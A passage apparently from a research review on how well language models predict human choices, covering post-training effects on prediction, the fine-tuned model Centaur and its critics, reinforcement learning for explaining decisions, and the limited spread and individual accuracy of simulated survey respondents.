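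Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. Instruction tuning added an estimated 6.5 points directly, probably because the tuned models followed the instructions better, but subtracted 1.7 points by making their predictions less spread out. The comparison is not entirely fair to base models, because the researchers read base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters but asked the tuned models to state percentages. Some of the benefit of tuning may therefore come from this difference in method.

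These results suggest that the studies disagree partly because they score predictions differently and partly because Psych-201 supplies each person's history. Nobody has tested this by scoring the same models on the same lotteries, with and without the history, by both measures. An observer inferring someone's preferences usually has a record of that person's earlier choices, which favours base models. But the observer also has to tell the model which goal to assume, and assistants may be better at using that description. None of these studies tested how well models predict people with different known goals.

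### How rewards change the probabilities

A common form of assistant training explains how a model can lose information about people. The developer rewards responses that human raters prefer, and adds a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training tries to maximize

average reward − b × KL(new, old)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's responses. It is zero only if the two models are identical. The number b sets the strength of the penalty. A larger b gives rewards less influence, the opposite of the effect of the b in the Boltzmann formula.

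In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley show that the best possible result of this training is

new probability = old probability × exp(r / b) / Z

where r is the reward for a response and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this the tilted distribution. Substituting it into the training objective turns the objective into b × ln(Z) − b × KL(new, tilted). The first term is fixed, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which means that the new model matches the tilted distribution exactly.

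Suppose a base model gives a probability of 0.4 that a person will accept an unfair offer, and that this is the true share. Suppose also that training rewards acceptance by 1 more than refusal, perhaps because raters like cooperative responses, and that b is 0.5. The odds of acceptance are then multiplied by exp(1 / 0.5), or 7.4:

0.4 × 7.4 / (0.4 × 7.4 + 0.6) = 0.83

The trained model predicts that 83% of people will accept, and its negative log-likelihood rises from 0.67 to 1.14.

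However, its correlation may hardly change. If people accept four offers 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, the same tilt turns a perfect base model's predictions into 65%, 83%, 92% and 97%, which still correlate at 0.96 with the true shares. A uniform preference for acceptance therefore cannot explain why Llama 3 70B's correlation in bargaining went from positive to negative. Training must have changed its predictions by different amounts in different situations, for example by favouring acceptance most strongly after treatment that makes people refuse.

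The formula is closely related to Boltzmann rationality. If the base model gave every response the same probability, the trained model would choose like a Boltzmann-rational agent whose utility was the raters' reward. Training on the reward therefore shifts the model's probabilities from what people do towards what a nearly rational agent would do to please the raters.

Raising the temperature, a setting that evens out a model's probabilities, would make the trained model's answers more random but would not undo the tilt. In the example, it would move the 83% towards 50%, but never down to the true 40%. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) reports a similar failure in simulated negotiations, where raising the temperature did not restore the spread of behaviour seen in people.

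Shapira and colleagues use the tilting formula to explain their results, but they did not measure the rewards. Raters judge an assistant's answers, so the explanation holds only if a preference for agreeable answers carries over to predictions about other people, such as bargainers. The formula also describes an ideal result that real training may not reach, and it applies only if there is a penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with b at zero the objective depends only on the reward, not on the base model. Nothing in the objective then preserves what the model learned about people in pretraining.

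### Reasoning and conversational assistants

In the gambling study by Ge and colleagues, which examined the choices 20 models made themselves, models trained to reason kept closest to expected value, while conversational ones chose slightly more like people. The leading models differ in too many ways to show what caused this split, so Ge and colleagues also compared conversational and reasoning versions of three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B. In every pair, the version trained for mathematical reasoning was closer to expected value. It was usually a little less like people too, although the reasoning version of Olmo-3-7B was slightly more like them.

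The researchers fitted a version of prospect theory to each model's choices to measure how strongly they responded to differences in value. For gambles with gains, this sensitivity was 96 for people, 56 for the conversational version of Qwen3-30B, and 726 for the reasoning version. For losses, the conversational version chose almost at random, as people did, while the reasoning version was about as consistent as the fitting procedure allowed. Ge and colleagues warn that such estimates can be unstable, but the figures still show how a model can become more rational but less useful as a stand-in for people.

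Ge and colleagues also examined Olmo 3 models after successive stages of post-training. Developers first train these models to imitate example answers, then to favour preferred answers, and finally to earn rewards for answers that a program can check. The reasoning and conversational versions already differed after the first stage, and the later stages had no systematic effect. This suggests that imitation, which the tilting formula does not cover, caused much of the difference. But the test could easily have missed later changes, because the reasoning models' choices between described gambles were almost perfectly consistent after the first stage.

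The study shows that reasoning training moves models closer to expected value than conversational training does. It doesn't show whether conversational training makes a model's choices more or less like people's, because none of the 20 models was a base model.

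## How much does fine-tuning on human choices add to what pretraining supplies?

Fine-tuning on human choices improves predictions a lot when the new data come from the same kinds of experiment as the training data. In one family of models, it improved these predictions more than making the pretrained model 23 times larger did. In unfamiliar experiments, the size of the pretrained model matters much more, and a large model without fine-tuning can predict people's choices better than a small fine-tuned one.

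Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning shows roughly how much pretraining left out. The comparison can overstate the gap, because fine-tuning may also lead the model to apply knowledge it already had. For instance, pretraining may have taught a model that people dislike losses, while fine-tuning teaches it how much weight to give this when predicting someone playing for points.

### Centaur

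The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains transcripts of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 participants made 10.7 million choices. They trained the model to predict only the participants' responses in these transcripts.

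The researchers left Llama's own parameters fixed and added low-rank adapters, which are small corrections to each layer. A layer multiplies its input X by a large table of numbers W, and the adapter adds a second term:

output = XW + αXL₁L₂

L₁ is tall and narrow and L₂ is short and wide, so their product has the same shape as W but takes far fewer numbers to store. α sets the strength of the correction. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W has 67 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter, as used for Centaur, has about 131,000.

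The adapters amounted to 0.15% of Llama's 70 billion parameters, which is still about 105 million, or ten for every choice in the data. The small percentage therefore doesn't establish that nearly all of Centaur's ability was already in Llama, and only tests on new data can show how much the training added. The table gives the negative log-likelihoods from four such tests, with the scores of specialized models that psychologists had developed for each kind of task.

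| Test | Llama | Centaur | Specialized models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the training experiments | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| A training task with a new story | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| A training task with a third option | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.92 | 1.65 | – |

On new participants, Centaur assigned human choices a log-likelihood 0.14 nats per response higher than its base model, Llama, did. If this difference held over 100 responses, Centaur would give a participant's actual sequence of choices about 1.2 million times the probability that Llama gave it.

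Llama almost matched the specialized models before any fine-tuning, which suggests that pretraining alone supplies a good deal. However, the comparison favours language models, because the researchers fitted each specialized model with a single set of parameters for all participants, while a language model can adjust to each participant as the transcript grows.

The other three tests used tasks that differed more from the training data. In the first, participants made pairs of linked choices to find a reward, but the story was about magic carpets instead of the spaceships in Psych-101. The second added a third option to a task in which people learn which of two options pays more. The specialized model did badly on this task, scoring 0.98 compared with 1.10 for guessing, partly because its parameters came from the two-option version. The third tested logical reasoning, a type of experiment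 that the researchers had left out of the training data entirely. Centaur also clearly beat Llama in five of six further experiments, including ones on moral decisions and economic games.

In their later work on post-training, Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on Psych-201 tasks it had not been trained on. The average gain was d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10). This effect is fairly small, but it is at least twice the average loss they found from training models to follow instructions or to reason. Some of what Centaur learned from human choices therefore carries over to new tasks.

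### Small models and unfamiliar experiments

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated the training with 14 base models ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, which let them compare the benefit of fine-tuning with that of a larger pretrained model. The table gives the smallest and largest Qwen models' average scores on new participants across 38 tasks from Psych-101.

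| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.731 | 0.528 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.647 | 0.509 | 0.138 |

Without fine-tuning, the larger model was 0.084 better than the smaller one, and fine-tuning improved the smaller model by more than twice that amount. All 14 fine-tuned models beat the untuned Qwen3-14B, the best base model in the study. With larger adapters, even a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the researchers' reproduction of Centaur.

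Fine-tuning added less to larger models, presumably because they had already learned more of the same things in pretraining. The gain for Llama models fell from 0.295 at 1 billion parameters to 0.158 at 8 billion. It may not keep falling at that rate, since Centaur's base model, with 70 billion parameters, still gained 0.14. However, the two studies averaged their scores differently.

More data from the same experiments would probably not help much. Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the training data for Qwen3-14B, and the successive gains were 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. Every sample included all 160 experiments, so these gains do not measure what a wider range of experiments would add.

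However, on 18 Psych-201 experiments that were not in the training data, only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat the untuned Qwen3-14B, which scored 0.869. The next table shows how much a tenfold increase in model size improved predictions.

| Models and experiments | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, training experiments | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3, unfamiliar experiments | 0.118 | 0.104 |
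| Llama 3, training experiments | 0.177 | 0.026 |
| Llama 3, unfamiliar experiments | 0.204 | 0.172 |

Fine-tuning closed most of the gap between small and larger models on the training experiments, but very little of it on unfamiliar ones. This suggests that much of what a model learns from fine-tuning, such as how often people switch between two slot machines after a loss, is specific to certain kinds of experiment. Its ability to predict behaviour in a new kind of experiment depends much more on pretraining.

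The count of three out of 14 does not show that fine-tuning fails on new tasks, because most of the fine-tuned models were much smaller than the untuned one they had to beat, and four of them could not take in the longer transcripts whole. The best score among the Qwen and Llama models after fine-tuning was 0.788, clearly better than 0.869. Centaur's gain of d = 0.28 is also evidence of some benefit. The untuned model's score is evidence of a general ability to predict people only if the model was not drawing on published reports of the same experiments.

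Everyday decisions are likely to be unfamiliar to a model fine-tuned on Psych-101, because choosing a flat or a job differs more from the tasks in that dataset than most other laboratory experiments do. For inferring preferences from such decisions, a large pretrained model may be more useful than a small one with excellent scores on familiar experiments.

On at least one task, part of Centaur's gain from fine-tuning may reflect information that a good prompt could supply. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested other language models on a task in which people make pairs of linked choices. The models had no special training on the task but were given retrieved information about its structure. They came close to Centaur's fit to human behaviour, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant.

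### Does the gain come from people repeating themselves?

A fine-tuned model could predict people's choices well while making little use of the problem they face. Many participants repeat their last choice or alternate regularly, so their earlier responses alone can reveal a lot about the next one. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. They found that Centaur could beat specialized models even when the prompt contained no psychological task, and that it did worse than those models on other tasks without the choice history.

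Centaur's results on choices13k, the large set of gambling problems, also show how much it relies on a participant's earlier answers. Binz and colleagues found that it scored better than the estimated noise ceiling, which was possible because the estimate didn't account for how earlier answers help predict later ones. When they had Centaur predict each response separately, it only matched the specialized models and reached about half of the performance the ceiling allowed. Centaur's lead over existing theories of risky choice therefore seems to come from information about the individual participant, not from a better account of how people evaluate gambles.

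Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. The first version removed the instructions, the second replaced them with an order to always answer J, and the third kept only the participant's responses. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks in the first two versions and on two of the four in the third. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns.

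The order to answer J is a weaker test than it appears, because the rest of the transcript shows a participant who presses other keys too. The best prediction is that this person will keep ignoring the order. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) distinguishes between participating in an experiment and continuing a story about a participant, which is Centaur's task in all 160 experiments. A model could therefore fail to obey an instruction and still correctly predict the behavior of a person who disobeys it.

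Liu and Ding's own results also show that Centaur uses more than the history of responses, since it predicted best with the original prompt on every task. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, made the same point in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* (2026). He thought the criticism had shifted the burden of proof but had not refuted the wider research programme.

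Oh and Gobet tested the shortcut explanation more broadly, with eight of their fine-tuned models on 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived when they removed part of the prompt:

retention = (ln k − altered score) / (ln k − original score)

Here k is the number of possible responses, and ln k is the negative log-likelihood of guessing. Retention is 1 if nothing is lost, 0 if the model only matches guessing, and negative if it does worse. The last column of the table shows what each result would mean for a two-option task with an original score of 0.49, where guessing scores 0.69.

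| Prompt | Average retention | Example score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Without instructions | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| With the content of stimuli and feedback masked | −0.12 | 0.72 |
| History of choices only | −0.26 | 0.75 |

The masked prompts kept the layout of each trial but replaced its details with phrases such as "some points" or "a shape". Performance fell sharply, so the models must have been using what participants saw and what feedback they received. Xie and Zhu had found that history alone supported good predictions on two tasks with strong sequential patterns. This result held again on those two tasks, but not on average across the larger set.

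Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In one experiment, participants picked the odd one out from sets of three unrelated objects, so the order carried no information, and shuffling hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. In another, each offer of money depended on the participant's previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions, as it should if the models had learned how the experiment worked.

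These tests answer the strongest version of the shortcut objection, that history is enough by itself. But they show what the fine-tuned models rely on, not how much information the history contains. The masked prompts look unlike anything in the training data, and a model trained on histories alone might do much better than guessing. The tests also used smaller models than Centaur.

Removing the instructions makes the model's predictions only slightly worse, which is a concern for inferring preferences. Instructions often state the participant's goal, such as finding out which trees grow best in each of two gardens. An observer needs to adjust its predictions when the stated goal changes, and a model that predicts almost as well without the instructions might adjust them too little. The ablations do not settle whether it would, because everyone in an experiment usually has the same goal and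 the feedback often makes that goal obvious.

### When the model makes its own choices

A model that predicts individual choices well can still behave unlike a person when it generates a whole sequence of them. Suppose someone makes 100 choices and switches options only once, when the first option stops giving rewards. A model that always assigns a probability of 0.95 to repeating the previous choice will predict 98 of the 99 later choices well. But when it generates its own choices, it will switch about once every 20 choices, regardless of which option is giving rewards.

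*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) reports signs of this problem in Centaur. In the paper's first task, one option paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds switched after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the recorded choices better than Llama did, but when it made its own choices it adapted less to the reversal. In some runs it chose the same option throughout, and in others it seemed to switch almost at random.

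This comparison does not isolate the effect of training on human choices, because a learning formula, not people, produced the recorded choices, and the Llama models were assistant versions.

The second task did use human data. Participants chose between two options either once or six times, and people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialized model, but when it made the choices itself, it did not explore more when it had more left. In the third task, which was not in its training data, participants had to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changed. Centaur made far more errors than people, and a specialized model was better at both predicting and generating behaviour.

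Binz and colleagues had reported a more favourable result for the task with one or six choices. Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1, close to the 52.8 that people earned, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. Both findings could be right, because a model can earn as much as people without changing its behaviour at the same points. Namazova and colleagues looked at how the share of good choices changed from trial to trial, which is a more demanding test of whether the model behaves like a person.

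These failures matter more for simulating participants than for inferring preferences from recorded choices. The probability of a recorded sequence is the product of the probabilities of each choice given the real choices before it, so the observer never has to sample choices from the model. But if the model mostly predicts that people will repeat their earlier choices, whatever they want, the observer can infer almost nothing about their preferences from the record.

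### Prediction without a theory

Some critics object that Centaur would not explain human thought even if it matched human behaviour perfectly. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that predicting behaviour well does not mean explaining it. They also argue that Centaur lacks the basic limits of a human mind and behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. Orr and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describe it as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

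Oh and Gobet accept that their models are not theories, but propose using them to estimate noise ceilings. If a fine-tuned model predicts certain choices much better than a theory does, those choices contain a pattern that the theory has missed. They consider this method reliable only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

Binz and colleagues used Centaur in this way to improve a model of bounded rationality. Participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only if there is a tie. A formula based on this hypothesis scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5 on a measure that penalizes poor fit and extra parameters, where lower is better.

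The researchers then examined choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average:

score = s × (ratings weighted 1, ½, ¼, ⅛) + (1 − s) × (number of positive ratings)

The weights run from the most to the least reliable expert, and s sets how much people rely on these weights. Suppose the first and fourth experts like product A, while the second, third and fourth like product B. A's score is 1.125s + 2(1 − s) and B's is 0.875s + 3(1 − s), so A scores higher only if s is above 0.8. With random error added as in Boltzmann rationality, the new model scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur.

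The readable formula separates how people combine evidence from the randomness of their choices, so a researcher can change one part and calculate the effect. This helps with inferring preferences, but the formula's score does not capture it. Centaur returns only choice probabilities, so the objection that it lacks a theory matters for inferring preferences as well as for the aims of psychology. The example also shows, however, that a model without a theory can help researchers find one.

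### Training a model to explain its predictions

Another approach is to train a language model to write out its reasons before it predicts. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and choices13k. For each problem, the model wrote 12 different explanations, each followed by a prediction of how many people would choose option B. The main reward was

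1 − |predicted share − actual share|

For example, if 71% of people chose B and the model predicted 60%, it received a score of 0.89. Training then increased the probability of explanations that scored above the average of the 12, without specifying which theory of choice the model should use.

On new problems, the squared error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0148. Two kinds of ordinary fine-tuning, including the one used for Centaur, did about equally well, at 0.0144 and 0.0155. The best specialized network had reached 0.0113, and a version of prospect theory with a neural network had reached 0.0204. In the study by Liu and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning had pushed GPT-4o's predictions towards expected value. This result shows that reasoning need not have that effect if the reward depends on what people do.

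The trained model's explanations mostly mentioned expected value and risk aversion, and less often loss aversion or a preference for certainty. They also changed with the training data. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human choices with those of an expected-value maximizer, the explanations focused on calculating expected values. When the artificial choices favored options with fewer outcomes, the explanations mentioned complexity more often. With random data, the model learned to predict 50% every time and its explanations became gibberish.

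To test whether the explanations affected the predictions, the researchers swapped explanations between the original and trained models. They removed the final prediction from each explanation before the swap, then had the other model make its own prediction.

| Model making the prediction | Error with its own explanation | Error with the other model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0694 | 0.0212 |
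| Trained | 0.0148 | 0.0695 |

With the trained model's explanations, the original model achieved 88% of the improvement without any change to its parameters. This fits the idea that pretraining had supplied much of the necessary knowledge, and that the original model mainly failed to select the right considerations and give them the right weight. However, the explanations often compared the options and worked towards a conclusion, so they may have revealed the answer even without the final figures. Explanations from the models with ordinary fine-tuning did not help the original model.

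Reinforcement learning depended on a capable starting model. Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model, predicted choices well after ordinary fine-tuning, with an error of 0.0162, but its error was 0.0526 with reinforcement learning. In its explanations, the model failed to calculate and compare expected values.

Zhu and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning mainly brings out theories already in the pretrained model. They doubt that a language model trained only on text written before Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory would discover the theory if it were rewarded for accurate predictions. If they are right, this training can show which known human biases explain a set of choices, but is unlikely to reveal one that nobody has described.

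## Do language models capture the noise in choices and the differences between people?

Prompted language models usually give less varied answers than people do, and a short description of a person barely helps them predict what that person will do. Training on human answers restores much of the missing variation, but a model can match the variation in a group without being able to predict which person would give which answer.

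### Why the probabilities matter

Suppose someone picks A over B seven times in ten, and an observer who starts with even odds wants to know which they prefer. If a language model gives a 0.7 probability that the person chooses the option they prefer, the three choices of B cancel three of the choices of A, as in the snack example. The four remaining choices of A give odds of (0.7 / 0.3)^4, or about 30 to 1, that the person prefers A. The table compares this with two other models.

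| Probability given to the preferred option | Odds that the person prefers A |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 0.70 | 30 to 1 |
| 0.95 | 130,000 to 1 |

All three models predict that people usually choose what they prefer, so they would score equally on a test that only counted correct guesses. But they lead to different decisions. If the person now says they prefer B, and the observer thinks such statements are right 99 times in 100, the odds under the 0.7 model shift to about 3 to 1 in favour of B. Under the 0.95 model, they are still about 1,300 to 1 in favour of A, so the observer overrules the person.

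A model that returned only the most likely choice would be useless here because it would in effect give the other choice a probability of 0. A record containing both A and B would then be impossible under either preference.

The observer also needs to know whether the variation comes from noise in each choice or from stable differences between people. Suppose 70% of the people who prefer A always choose A and the other 30% always choose B out of habit, with the reverse pattern among people who prefer B. Someone then chooses A ten times in a row. The odds that they prefer A are only 2.3 to 1, because the last nine choices add no information to the first. An observer who assumed that each choice independently had a 70% chance of matching the person's preference would put the odds at about 4,800 to 1.

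In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) separated noise from stable differences between people, using survey data from about 2,000 people who had answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart. After subtracting the average answer to each question, they attributed 61% of the remaining variation to stable differences and 39% to noise. A model that ignored either would therefore miss much of this variation.

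### Answers that vary too little

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 US adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and have since updated the work with Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours. The researchers then gave the model the transcript, the person's answers to other survey questions, or both, and had it answer new questions as that person. For 200 people, they ran the simulation that used both sources a second time and compared its consistency between runs with the consistency of the people, who had repeated the questions after two weeks.

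| Share of answers that stayed the same | Simulation | People |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, on attitudes and background | 95% | 80% |
| Personality questionnaire | 91% | 58% |
| Economic games | 87% | 53% |

Estimating probabilities by running such a simulation many times would give figures that are much too extreme. Asking the model for the probabilities directly worked better. When Park and colleagues had it state a probability for each possible survey answer, the figures were well calibrated, meaning that answers rated at 70% came up about 70% of the time. When the model had people's interviews and surveys, its forecasts had 28% less squared error than a forecast that gave everyone the sample's overall share for each answer. The improvement was 3% when the model had only demographic details.

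This is encouraging, but a calibrated 70% could still mean either that the person wavers between answers or that the person always gives the same answer and the model can't predict with certainty which one. The difference is unimportant for a single prediction, but it matters a great deal over ten predictions about the same person, as the example of habitual choosers shows.

Models also have trouble producing noise on request. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models made ten decisions in a row with prescribed probabilities and could see their earlier choices. Some reached an even split by switching actions 80% to 99% of the time, whereas a fair coin would switch half the time. When told to choose one action with probability 1/3, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, while independent random choices would do so in about 12. The models were making their own choices,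 not predicting people's, but the results are another reason to read off a model's probabilities instead of having it act out the choices.

Simulated groups also vary too little. Ahn and colleagues compared models' predictions with human answers in four datasets. In three of them, the typical standard deviation of the predictions was 49% to 63% of the human figure, while in the fourth, a political survey, it was 99%. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) simulated people from their earlier survey answers. On a questionnaire about quantitative and intuitive skills, the simulated scores averaged close to the human scores but varied less from person to person.

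A good predictor's guesses naturally vary somewhat less than the people it predicts. If an observer knows little about the members of a group, the best guess for each is near the average, even though the members themselves may not be. Treating these guesses as a sample of what people would do is therefore a mistake. In the study by Park and colleagues, a conventional statistical model trained on the survey had 85% of the human spread, about the same as the simulations given interviews and surveys (87%). The simulations given only demographic details had 70%, which is narrower than we would expect from good prediction alone.

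Narrow answers can also be wrong on average. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), earlier researchers found that models' answers on a topic varied little and leaned strongly one way. The direction changed unpredictably from topic to topic, so no single correction would fix the problem.

### Exaggerated effects

Too little spread makes experimental effects look larger when researchers express them as Cohen's d, which doubles if the spread within the groups halves. Park and colleagues simulated five published experiments and found that the typical effect was 8.2 times too large when the model was given demographic details and 4.9 times too large when it was given interviews and surveys. The narrow spread accounted for an estimated 54% and 37% of the inflation, respectively. The rest arose because the model exaggerated the difference between the groups' averages.

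The same problem also appears beyond these five experiments. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to simulate 70 survey experiments containing 469 effects. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as strongly as pooled human forecasts did, but GPT-4's predictions were systematically too large.

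An observer who relies on a model like this will attribute too much of what people do to their circumstances. Suppose that people who want a gadget buy it 90% of the time, and that a "last one left" sign raises purchases among people who don't want it from 20% to 30%. When the sign is up, people who want the gadget are then three times as likely to buy it as people who don't. If a model exaggerates the sign's effect and predicts 80% instead of 30%, that ratio falls to about 1.1, and the observer learns almost nothing from a purchase about whether the buyer wanted the gadget.

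### Can rescaling fix it?

If post-trained models were only overconfident, an observer could correct them by moving their probabilities closer to even. Suppose a base model correctly predicts that 60% of people press the left key, and post-training raises this prediction to 90%. The negative log-likelihood rises from 0.67 to 0.98, but accuracy stays at 60% because both models still give the left key the higher probability. Lowering the 90% to 60% would bring the negative log-likelihood back to 0.67.

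Binz and colleagues checked whether overconfidence could explain why assistants predicted people worse than base models in Psych-201, their large collection of psychology experiments. For tasks with a fixed set of responses, they measured how often each model's most likely response matched the person's. If post-training had only made the models more deterministic, this accuracy would have stayed the same or risen, but it consistently fell. Post-training had therefore changed which response the models gave the highest probability, and evening out the probabilities cannot reverse that. Overconfidence may still explain part of the assistants' worse predictions.

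### What a description of a person adds

Psych-201 also records facts about its participants, which let Binz and colleagues test a popular way of making models imitate individuals. They placed a short interview before each transcript, with the participant's answers to questions such as "What is your age?" It covered age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available. Adding the interview barely changed how well the models predicted behaviour, with effects ranging from d = −0.02 (slightly worse) to d = 0.02 (slightly better). Results were similar for base models and assistants, and in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

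The result suggests that an observer who has a record of someone's choices gains little from also knowing facts such as the person's age. Each transcript already contained the participant's earlier responses, and a few dozen choices may reveal whatever age would have suggested about the next one. Such facts may still be informative when no such record is available.

Without that record, a profile of the person helps only a little. Ahn and colleagues examined simulations of people in a set of 19 studies and measured how much of the variation around each question's average the model could explain. GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% with no information about the person, 2.2% with demographic details and 4.4% with a full record of earlier surveys. In all four of their datasets, predicting the average answer for everybody was more accurate than using the language model's predictions for individuals. A model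 can therefore achieve high accuracy in such studies mostly by predicting what people in general say.

Most of what the models missed was specific to individual questions. Some people give higher answers than others to nearly everything, but this accounted for only about a tenth of the stable differences between people. The rest varied by question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do and coriander less. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while a person's own answer from a few weeks earlier recovered 58%. The earlier answer had a large advantage because it was an answer to the same question.

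Park and colleagues got better results with interviews. The table shows how often different methods matched a person's answers to 150 General Social Survey questions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

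Unlike the simulations that Ahn and colleagues examined, these clearly beat a method that ignored the individual. One likely reason is that the interviews were relevant to many of the questions. Park and colleagues had removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, but the transcripts still stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Relevance also mattered in Ahn and colleagues' study, where the language model recovered far more about individuals on questions about policies than on other topics. The length of the interview mattered less, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript.

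The interviews did not help predict choices in economic games, which involved real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average error was 0.27 with demographic details and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Within each game, the simulations' choices had an average correlation of only 0.11 with those of the people they imitated. In one game, the simulations put 56% of their money into a common pool, while people put in 74%.

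Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal people's values but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. This is a serious limitation for an observer who wants to interpret choices. What people say about themselves may help establish what they want, but it did not help the model predict what they did in these games.

A person's choices in one task may help predict their choices in another. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people who each took part in several of 12 tasks. They trained a model to predict a person's decisions in one task from the same person's behaviour in another. On new people, it predicted better than Centaur, which Binz and colleagues had fine-tuned on psychology experiments. Some of that improvement may have come from learning how people in general approach these 12 tasks,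 so the comparison alone doesn't show how much the person's other choices contributed.

### Training on individuals and on groups

Fine-tuning can correct the spread of a model's answers without improving its predictions about individuals. In the 19 studies, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on people's earlier survey answers raised the spread of its answers from 63% to 93% of the spread in people's answers. However, Ahn and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model recovered less than half as much of the question-specific differences between people as the original had. This is possible because a model can match the overall spread while assigning answers to the wrong people, as would happen if its predictions were shuffled among the people in a study.

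A larger training set had a similar result. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected individual responses from 210 experiments and trained a model on 170 of them. The training improved the model's match to the distribution of human answers in the other 40 experiments by 36%. When Ahn and colleagues tested the model on individuals in those 40 experiments, it explained 1.8% of the variation around the average answers, the same as GPT-4o mini, which had no such training.

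*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduced Chiron, a model designed to capture both the noise in choices and the differences between people. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on three tasks at once: estimating psychological traits from a person's records, predicting answers withheld from those records, and reproducing the distribution of answers in social science experiments.

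The third task required each participant's answers, which researchers rarely publish. Papers usually report only the number of participants in each condition, their average answer and the spread. Ye and colleagues therefore started with answers that language models had generated, and edited as few of them as they could until each group matched the published figures. This gave them 23,191 artificial respondents from 63 experiments. They then trained Chiron on all the different answers to each prompt. If 60 of 100 respondents agree with a statement and 40 disagree, the model scores best when it gives agreement a probability of 0.6, so training doesn't push it towards a single answer.

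| | Chiron | Original Qwen model | Three frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on individuals' answers | 0.504 | 0.382 | 0.393 to 0.418 |
| Average error in effect size (Cohen's d) | 0.224 | 0.798 | 1.254 to 3.895 |

The individual test covered 29 kinds of data, mostly questionnaires. The effect sizes came from experiments that Ye and colleagues had kept out of the training data. In one pair of conditions, the frontier models' simulated participants did not vary at all. Chiron's simulated participants varied more realistically, which also made its simulations less likely to show significant effects. They correctly showed no significant effect in 14 comparisons, compared with 2 to 5 for the other models, but they detected only 20 of the real effects, compared with 29 to 31.

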